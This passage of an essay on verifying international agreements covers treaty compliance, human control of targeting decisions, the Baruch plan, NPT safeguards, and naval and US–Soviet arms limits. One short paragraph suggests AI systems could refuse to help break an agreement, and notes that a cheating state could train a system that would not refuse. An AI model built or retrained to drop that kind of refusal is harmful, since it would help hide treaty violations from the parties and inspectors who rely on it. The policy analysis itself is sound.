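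Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around all three technical layers until much more research and testing is done. The work from 2026 is progress, but it is still far from equipment that two rivals would trust with their security. Until such equipment exists, inspectors can compensate with greater access, most simply by reading the code. The methods that are ready first therefore often expose the most, so an agreement signed soon would face a severe trade-off between verification and secrecy. Sometimes a clever device can ease this trade-off. In the 1980s, American negotiators proposed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

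### People who might talk

The other three layers depend on people. Governments could protect and reward staff who report violations, let inspectors interview engineers, and use their own spies and intercepted messages. They could start all three with little preparation. Spying does not need the other side's consent, but a government may be unable to share its evidence without revealing how it got it.

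Nobody knows how well these methods would work against a state that picks loyal staff and punishes informers. Larger projects are more likely to be exposed. If each member of a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project of 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure within the year, while a project of 20 would have an 18% chance. If AI systems keep taking over the work of building their successors, secret projects will need fewer people and these methods will become less effective.

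Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI systems could refuse to help break an agreement. They think developers could probably achieve this for current systems with a few years' work. But a state that planned to cheat would have a strong incentive to train a system that would not refuse.

### Did the officer decide?

None of the equipment can show whether a human decides on an attack. Inspectors might confirm that a weapon has an approval button, and a tamper-proof log might prove that somebody pressed it and when. But the log would look the same whether the officer had studied the target or simply trusted the machine.

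The share of targets an officer rejects may not show how carefully he checks them. The officer with twenty seconds for each target caught two of the machine's ten mistakes, so he rejected two of the hundred targets. A careful officer with a better machine, which made only two mistakes, would also reject two. To tell the two officers apart, an inspector would need to see the intelligence behind each target and work out which were mistakes.

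No military is likely to hand that over to a rival. Even the times in the log would be sensitive. If they showed that a ship's crew usually takes forty seconds to approve a shot, an enemy would know how fast its missiles had to be.

States could instead agree on limits that are easier to observe, such as how many armed drones one operator may supervise, and invite each other to watch exercises. These checks would show whether a force could keep its promise, but not how it would behave in a war. Whistleblowers and interviews might reveal more, since officers know whether their commanders expect them to approve everything.

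A state could also check compliance after a suspicious attack by asking the other state who approved it, what that person knew and how long the decision took. The other state might lie, and its answers would come too late for the victims, but answering questions about a single attack would expose far fewer secrets than permanent inspection of the whole targeting system.

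## How did international control of nuclear technology fare?

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body, rather than individual countries, own and run the dangerous nuclear plants, because rivals would find it hard to inspect each other's. The Soviet Union refused, and the two countries built thousands of bombs. In 1968 governments settled for the more modest Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries run their own nuclear industries and inspectors check the material. Almost every state has joined the treaty, and nine states have nuclear weapons.

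### An owner instead of a policeman

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the plan for international ownership, which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. Five consultants to the US State Department wrote it. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, led the committee that appointed them, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, chaired the group. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, taught the others how it worked.

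Acheson's committee thought that banning atomic bombs and having an agency with "merely police-like powers" inspect for them offered little hope of security. A reactor could serve a power station or a bomb programme, so inspectors would often have to guess what a government meant to do with it.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. The authority would also run the plants that made bomb material, and do research on atomic explosives so that it always knew more than any country that might cheat. Countries could still have power stations and research reactors under licence. Inspection would be much easier, because any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

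The consultants also planned for the agreement's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if each government seized whatever was on its soil, none would gain a decisive lead (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

Under the plan, the United States would share its knowledge in stages, ending with the design of the bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures could save a capable country up to a year on a bomb programme that would otherwise take five. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

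### Punishment without a veto

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators.

The five permanent members of the Security Council could veto any punishment. Baruch wanted them to give up that right in atomic matters because he was worried about breakout. A government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

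According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had deliberately left punishment out because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Most members of the UN General Assembly sided with Washington, so the veto was the Soviets' main protection at the UN. Delegates praised Baruch's speech in public, but TIME's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

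The clause may not have been worth the trouble. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war, which the United States could make without a Security Council vote.

### Who gives up what first?

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons, which only the United States had at the time. Countries would have three months to destroy their stocks and six to pass laws punishing violators, according to Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from the time.

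| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium | Countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones |
| Next | The Authority takes over dangerous plants, and the United States shares its knowledge in stages | Countries pass laws to punish violators |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | Countries work out how to check compliance |
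| Veto over punishment | Abolished | Kept |

Each government wanted the other to take the biggest risk before anyone knew whether the system would work. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, thought the order of steps the United States proposed was unfair. He said the Soviet Union had only two secrets to bargain with, how far its scientists had got and how much uranium it had, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

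Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could have withdrawn after the survey having given up very little. They treat it as one of Baruch's changes, but the Acheson–Lilienthal plan also began with raw materials, so he was not solely responsible for the imbalance.

The Soviets had some reason to complain. If the agreement failed, the Americans could replace any bombs they had destroyed, but the Soviets could not make the locations of their mines and factories secret again once they had revealed them. An American war plan of January 1946 had already picked out 17 Soviet cities as targets for atomic bombs. But the United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home from Europe while a large Soviet army stayed there, and it saw the bomb as its main protection against that army.

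Jervis's advice to break a large exchange into many small ones might have helped. For instance, the United States could have given up a few bombs for each Soviet region that the Authority surveyed. But the US government kept the size of its stockpile so secret that hardly any officials could have worked out the terms.

Gromyko also told the commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, as Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that summer. The Soviet line then softened a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes cables from Stalin's files, reports that in October a scientific adviser warned that the delegation appeared to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, though these would work within the Security Council, where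 the Soviet Union had a veto. This makes the Department of Energy's claim that neither side showed "the least inclination" to move slightly too strong, though Stalin may only have wanted a better answer to American criticism.

On 31 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

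### Secrets, supporters and scientists

Zaidi and Dafoe studied this episode for lessons about governing other powerful technologies, and one of their main findings is that secrecy made American policy worse. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, persuaded Truman that the United States would keep its monopoly for many years. He based this claim on a secret American effort to buy up the world's best uranium, and he would not share the evidence. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. They were nearly right, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing this openly.

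The mistake affected the negotiations directly, because a government that expects a long monopoly has little reason to trade it away. The military was misinformed too. The war plan of January 1946 called for 196 bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. Groves also failed to keep information from the Soviets. He approved a public account of the project because he thought it would be of little use to them, but their secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation.

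Zaidi and Dafoe also found that much of the support for international control was shallow. Its supporters included powerful people who cared mainly about American strength, some of whom expected to win public approval by negotiating and to blame the Soviets if the talks failed. Baruch's team thought its plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and preferred no deal to a compromise. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 considerably reduced support for international control, and by the middle of the year Truman had lost interest.

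Public opinion was little help, because people wanted incompatible things. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90% thought other countries would soon build one anyway. The next month, 67% wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% supported control through the Security Council.

The scientists had a mixed record. Only the scientists on the board knew enough to design the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, and Oppenheimer wrote most of it. But he also introduced a serious weakness by relying partly on "denaturing", which meant mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element so that it would not explode and the Authority could safely hand it to national power stations. The report admitted that a skilled country might undo the process. Other scientists attacked the idea as soon as they read it, and it has never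 worked as hoped.

Scientists lost most of their influence once the report was finished. Truman gave Baruch the power to shape policy largely because Congress trusted Baruch. The scientists were unhappy about this but had no effective response. They were also busy with a fight over whether the military or civilians should run atomic energy in the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that experts should learn politics and find allies. That is sensible advice, but even with more political skill, the scientists would still have needed Stalin's agreement.

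### Could any wording have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. He did not seem afraid of an arms race, and he would not allow foreign inspectors in. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides privately that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference or control. Many American officials thought that the United States could win an arms race and that it needed the bomb to defend Europe.

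After Hiroshima, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted to approach the Soviet Union about international control. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) suggests that the two countries "might well have reached an agreement" if Washington had taken his advice. Stimson would have made a friendlier start than Baruch, but his proposal was so vague that some people at the meeting where he presented it thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. He suggested a promise not to use atomic energy for war, but had not worked out how anyone would verify it.

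Historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and the clearest statement of Stalin's intentions came from Gromyko about forty years later. Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". But if Stalin refused partly because he expected Truman to refuse, the two leaders faced, to some extent, an assurance problem, and a convincing American offer might have mattered.

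It is hard to think of an offer that would have convinced Stalin. The United States could not have disarmed first, and Soviet leaders would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the American government as a threat to their regime. A better-drafted proposal would not have removed these obstacles. Zaidi and Dafoe think international control would have needed very different circumstances, such as equal military power on both sides, or Stalin's death in 1945 and a more accommodating successor.

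A smaller agreement might have had a better chance. Both plans dealt with the whole problem at once, including the only bombs in existence.

### The bargain of 1968

Governments then tried the method that Acheson's committee had rejected. In 1957 they set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that nobody used it for bombs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, gave the agency most of its inspection work. Some proposals for governing AI use the IAEA as their model.

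The treaty divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries build them. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons and to let the agency check their nuclear material. In return, they get the right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from all parties, including the nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though with no deadline. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

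The treaty requires nonproliferation now and leaves arms control to an unspecified future date. The superpowers could agree on it because its main restrictions fell on other countries, and because neither wanted West Germany, Japan or a dozen smaller states to have the bomb.

Many other countries accepted an unequal deal for less obvious reasons. Some had an ally with nuclear weapons, and others were under pressure to sign. Many also worried more about their neighbours than about the superpowers. A country that did not want to spend a fortune on a bomb could give up the option more safely if its neighbours did the same and someone checked that they had.

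### Counting kilograms

The IAEA calls its system of accounting and inspection "safeguards". A country first declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it. Plant operators keep records of everything that enters and leaves. Inspectors compare these records with the country's reports, measure samples, and use seals and cameras to check that nothing has moved between visits.

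They then calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 590 kg. It should have 600 kg, so 10 kg is missing.

The agency judges such a gap against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction, makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3–5%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and bomb designers prefer about 90%. The thresholds are arguably too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

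The missing 10 kg is more than a significant quantity, but it may not have been stolen. Plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes, and no measurement is perfect. Suppose the plant's measurements have a typical error of 1% of what passes through, or 80 kg. If inspectors want to catch 95% of thefts and accuse an honest operator only 5% of the time, they can reliably detect only losses of about 260 kg or more from the accounts, which is over 30 significant quantities.

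At a large plant that handles nuclear material as liquid or powder, accounting alone cannot rule out the theft of enough for one bomb. Inspectors can reduce this problem with cameras and more frequent measurements, and few countries have such plants. Most reactors use fuel in solid assemblies, which inspectors can simply count.

The agency also aims to inspect often enough to notice missing material before a country could turn it into a weapon, which means within about a month for separated plutonium and about a year for low-enriched uranium.

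### Iraq kept it off the books

A country can also leave nuclear material undeclared. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha. They checked the material that Iraq had declared and reported no diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings they had inspected.

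Iraq used several methods to enrich uranium, including one from the Manhattan Project that most experts thought no one would use again. After invading Kuwait, it planned to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and quickly build a single bomb between inspections.

The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, approved in 1997. A country that accepts it has to declare much more, including its uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces to test for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. They can then check whether all their information about a country is consistent, as well as whether its declared nuclear material is accounted for.

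About 140 states have brought the protocol into force. But it remains voluntary, so a country that wants to hide something can refuse it, although refusing may attract attention.

### North Korea was caught and left

The inspectors did better in North Korea. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let the agency begin full inspections until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium once, about 90 grams, but chemical analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. In 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

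North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs. The deal halted plutonium production for eight years. It broke down in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, since it had already served all but one day of the notice period. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

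Verification had therefore worked, and it had given other governments 14 years' warning, but they had no good way to act on it. An attack could have led North Korea to destroy Seoul, which is within range of its artillery, and China would not support sanctions severe enough to threaten the regime. Baruch had been right that detection is of little use if nobody acts on it, but abolishing the veto would not have made a war in Korea less dangerous.

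The exit clause made things worse because a country can use the treaty to obtain nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, then withdraw with three months' notice and use what it has learned to make weapons.

### Iran stayed in

Iran has remained a member of the NPT, which makes its case harder to judge. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The treaty allows enrichment, and the rule that applied to Iran at the time required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Building the plant in secret was therefore not clearly a violation, but inspectors soon learned that Iran had also hidden nuclear material and experiments, which did violate its obligations. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, the plant itself would have been a clear violation, because no country could have owned one.

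In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its enrichment and accept closer inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. Iran then exceeded the limits. By June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, and Iran had already done most of the work needed to enrich the uranium to weapons grade.

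On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The attacks damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also led Iran to restrict the inspectors, who could no longer verify where its highly enriched uranium was.

Other governments may contrast Iran, which was bombed although it stayed in the treaty and let inspectors visit its plants, with North Korea, which left the treaty, built a bomb and has not suffered such an attack. This comparison leaves out the reasons for the attack, which were Iran's long history of concealment and its lack of a convincing civilian need for so much uranium enriched to 60%. But a government deciding whether to admit inspectors will still notice that inspections did not protect Iran.

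### The review conference of 2026

NPT members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document. The meeting in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without one. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a sentence in the draft that said "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities.

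Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that, to try to reach agreement, the drafters had already dropped the reference to Iran's "non-compliance", all expressions of concern about North Korea's programme, and a direct call on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, which had expired in February.

The conference therefore produced no agreed commitment on AI and human control. In a 2022 paper for the previous conference, the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep humans in control of actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. A final document could have extended that promise to every NPT member, but only if they had all agreed to the whole document.

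Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that members last agreed on a final document in 2010. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the habit of letting a single regional dispute decide the outcome, as also happened in 2015 and 2022. The president's assessment may be too gloomy, because the treaty remains in force and inspections do not depend on the review. But the non-nuclear states use these conferences to press the nuclear powers on disarmament, and they have gone 16 years without an agreed result.

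### Nine states instead of twenty-five

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the five recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Only four countries, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, have built their first bomb since the NPT took effect, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty.

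The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason fewer countries built nuclear weapons than early forecasts predicted. Those forecasts tended to count countries that could build a bomb, and many of them turned out not to want one. The compliance record also makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because countries determined to have the bomb had good reason not to sign. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and South Africa joined only after it had given up its weapons.

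Alliances explain a good deal of the restraint among countries that could have built bombs. Japan and West Germany would have put their American protection at risk by trying. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 but did not give up its plan to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium until 1976, after American officials made clear that the two countries' security relationship was at stake. The United States also forced Taiwan to stop suspicious nuclear work in the 1970s and again in 1988. The treaty alone would probably not have been enough in these cases.

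Controls on nuclear exports have made bombs slower and more expensive to build. In 1974 India tested a device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on what its members may sell and under what conditions. Since 1992 members have generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to a non-nuclear state unless it accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. They weakened this rule in 2008 by making an exception for India.

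Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took uranium enrichment designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Export controls could not stop this trade, although intelligence agencies eventually broke up the network.

These causes are difficult to separate because they worked together. Suppliers could make safeguards a condition of sale because the IAEA existed to carry them out, and the United States could press an ally to keep a promise it had already signed. The treaty probably made the most difference to countries like Sweden, which had spent years working towards a bomb but had serious doubts about it. Giving up the option was easier when others were doing the same under inspection. For countries that badly wanted the bomb, the treaty could at best provide warning, and stopping them depended on whether a more powerful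 state had the means and the will to do it.

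## Why did the superpowers' arms limits hold, and why did they end?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not cap the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. The two superpowers began setting their own limits in 1972, and the last of these expired in February 2026. An earlier group of rivals had tried to limit their battleships in 1922.

### Five, five and three

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large new battle fleets that they could not easily afford. In Washington in February 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to stop. The *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (published by the UK Foreign Office in 1924) allowed the American and British navies 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy were allowed 175,000 tons each. No new ship could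 exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries could not start building any for ten years, with a few exceptions.

The parties also destroyed ships they already had. Japan gave up ten ships in service, six under construction and eight it had planned. Each navy had six months to strip a condemned ship of its guns and ammunition, and another year to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target.

The Japanese navy had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. The Americans knew how little Japan would accept because their codebreakers had read the delegation's telegrams. In return for Japan accepting the lower figure, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for either to fight near Japan. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head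 of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that the deal would shrink the American fleet. The United States had far more industry, so an open race would probably have left Japan with much less than 60% of the American tonnage.

The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each government had to tell the others the length, width and draught (depth below the waterline) of every new battleship, and a naval architect could estimate the weight from those figures. A ship 200 metres long and 32 metres wide, with a draught of 9 metres, might fill about 60% of a box with those dimensions. It would then weigh just under 35,000 tons. A spy on the quay might not notice another 1.3 metres of draught, which would add 5,000 tons. Italy's battleships of the mid-1930s weighed more than 40,000 tons, but its navy reported them as within the 35,000-ton limit.

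Most of the competition moved to other ships. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington* (Costlow, 2022) explains that the treaty capped smaller warships at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. Navies treated the maximum as a standard and competed in building cruisers to it, until a second treaty limited those too in 1930. The Washington treaty also let each navy convert two ships due to be scrapped into aircraft carriers. Two of Japan's conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

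On 29 December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. That was two days before the deadline for leaving on the earliest date allowed, 31 December 1936. Its departure ended the treaty for all five countries. Japan wanted equal fleets, but the US secretary of state, Hull (1934), replied in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security instead of equal armaments. This principle favored the United States, which was allowed a larger fleet than Japan.

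By then Japan had seized Manchuria, and naval officers who considered the ratio an insult had gained influence. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, thought they were mistaken because the treaty restrained American shipyards more than Japanese ones. During the war, American shipyards outbuilt Japan's, as he had feared.

### Agreements that limited no weapons

Washington and Moscow began with a more modest measure, a direct line of telegraph circuits that they agreed to set up in June 1963 to reduce the risk of a nuclear war through "accident, miscalculation, or surprise attack" (*Hot Line Agreement (1963)*). During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between them had taken hours to arrive. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward". The United States used the line during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to keep the Soviets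 from misreading American fleet movements in the Mediterranean, according to the commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963).

Ships' captains could also start a crisis. Soviet and American warships often followed each other closely or cut across each other's paths, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, each navy promised, among other things, to stay well clear of the other's ships and not to hinder its formations (Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*). Naval staffs negotiated the rules in two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical discussions held away from political attention.

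The two navies met every year to discuss complaints. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans complained of eight incidents involving the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting in Moscow. A legal adviser objected that the meeting existed to deal with violations, and that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach of the agreement. The Americans went, but declined the more extravagant entertainment.

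In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was praising his own navy's diplomacy, but as a hawk he had little reason to flatter the Soviets.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) was easier to enforce than most. A captain knows at once when another ship harasses his, and he can respond in kind the same day, so cheating brings little lasting gain. Neither side had to give up any ships. The two navies were still holding their annual review in 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018).

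### Counting silos from space

In May 1972 the superpowers signed two agreements on nuclear missiles, the result of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers on each side for five years. A launcher was either a silo for a long-range missile on land or a launch tube on a submarine. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the numbers, from which the totals follow:

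| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos on land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Maximum submarine tubes | 710 | 950 |

Either side could add submarine tubes up to the maximum, but only if it dismantled as many older launchers.

The United States accepted a missile total more than a quarter smaller than the Soviet Union's because it expected to fall further behind without a deal. The Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, while the United States had added none since 1967, according to the State Department's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. At that rate, the Soviets would have added another 1,000 by the time the freeze ended. American briefing notes, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), make the same argument but note that the Soviets might not have intended to build more.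 The United States also had more long-range bombers, and it was fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target.

The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could detect them. Missile silos take large construction projects to dig, and submarines are hard to hide while they are being built. Both sides agreed to rely on national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, so neither had to let in inspectors. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal anything from them.

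But satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The Soviet Union soon began putting several on its own missiles, and by the mid-1980s each side had thousands more long-range warheads than in 1972. As with the cruisers, the rivals competed in weapons their agreement did not cover, having limited only those that were easy to count.

The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against missiles. If one side can shoot down 100 warheads, the other has a reason to build 100 more. A weak defence could also make striking first more attractive, since it might stop the few missiles the other side had left to retaliate with. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, which a 1974 amendment reduced to one. It also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, and set up a commission to handle disputes,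 as the Department of State explains.

According to *SALT Treaties*, giving up these defences was fairly easy because both governments doubted they were worth the money. The United States finished its one permitted site, then shut it down in 1975 because it was too expensive. The Soviets kept theirs around Moscow. The limits also benefited them by stopping a competition in which American technology might have given the United States the lead.

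### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

The Soviet Union gave up exactly 1,000 more missiles than the United States but still had good reason to sign. Its own missiles of this type threatened Western Europe and Asia but could not reach most of the United States. The American missiles in Europe could hit Soviet territory, and Soviet leaders feared that the fastest might reach their command centres within about ten minutes. European governments wanted to be rid of the Soviet missiles.

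A complete ban is easier to check than a limit. If a country may have 500 missiles, an inspector who sees one has to know whether it is the 501st, but under a ban a single missile proves a violation. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors confirmed the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed, and could then visit listed sites at short notice, at first up to 20 times a year.

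Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, had made a banned missile and was still making a permitted one with a similar-looking first stage. American inspectors could measure what left the factory, and they used an X-ray machine to examine the parts that differed between the two missiles.

The Soviet Union had long treated most proposals for inspections as licensed spying. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became its leader in 1985, wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West, and in 1986 his government accepted inspections of military exercises in Europe. American negotiators had demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site, but when the Soviets appeared willing to agree, officials in Washington dropped the demand because they did not want Soviet inspectors in American weapons factories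 and intelligence facilities.

### Two violations

In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required new radars for early warning of missiles to be at the edge of a country and face outwards, but this one was hundreds of kilometres from the border and faced across Siberia. The rule existed because a radar deep inside a country could help guide a nationwide missile defence. Large radars take years to build, so an illegal one would be an early sign that such a defence was coming.

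The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking spacecraft. The United States raised the matter in the treaty's commission, publicly declared a violation in 1984 and later made further agreements on strategic weapons depend on the radar's removal, but it stayed in the treaty. In 1987 the Soviets let members of the US Congress visit the unfinished building. Two years later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union took it down. The Soviets may have chosen the site simply to save money, since a legal site further north would have meant building on frozen ground at much greater cost.

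The dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, ended differently. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a land-launched missile with a range the INF Treaty banned. Russia at first denied that any such missile existed. After American officials named it in 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but said its range was less than 500 kilometres.

In 2018, American intelligence officials explained how they thought Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty let a country test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. The officials said Russia had tested the 9M729 over a long distance from a fixed launcher and over a short distance from a mobile one, and had developed a banned missile by combining the two kinds of test. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as it provided, so inspectors could not visit a base to settle the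 question.

Russia in turn complained that launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles, which the United States denied. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the container for its own disputed missile, but American officials did not attend, arguing that seeing a container could not prove the missile's range.

Satellites and other intelligence had exposed both suspected violations. The outcomes differed because Gorbachev wanted new agreements badly enough to give up a radar, while Vladimir Putin's government apparently valued its missile more than the treaty. The United States had another reason to leave the INF Treaty in 2019. China had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the range that the treaty barred the United States from deploying on land.

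### Counting objects under a cover

New START, signed in 2010, finally counted warheads directly. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), each side could deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and heavy bombers, with a higher limit of 800 that included launchers and bombers not in use. The higher limit was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve ready to load.

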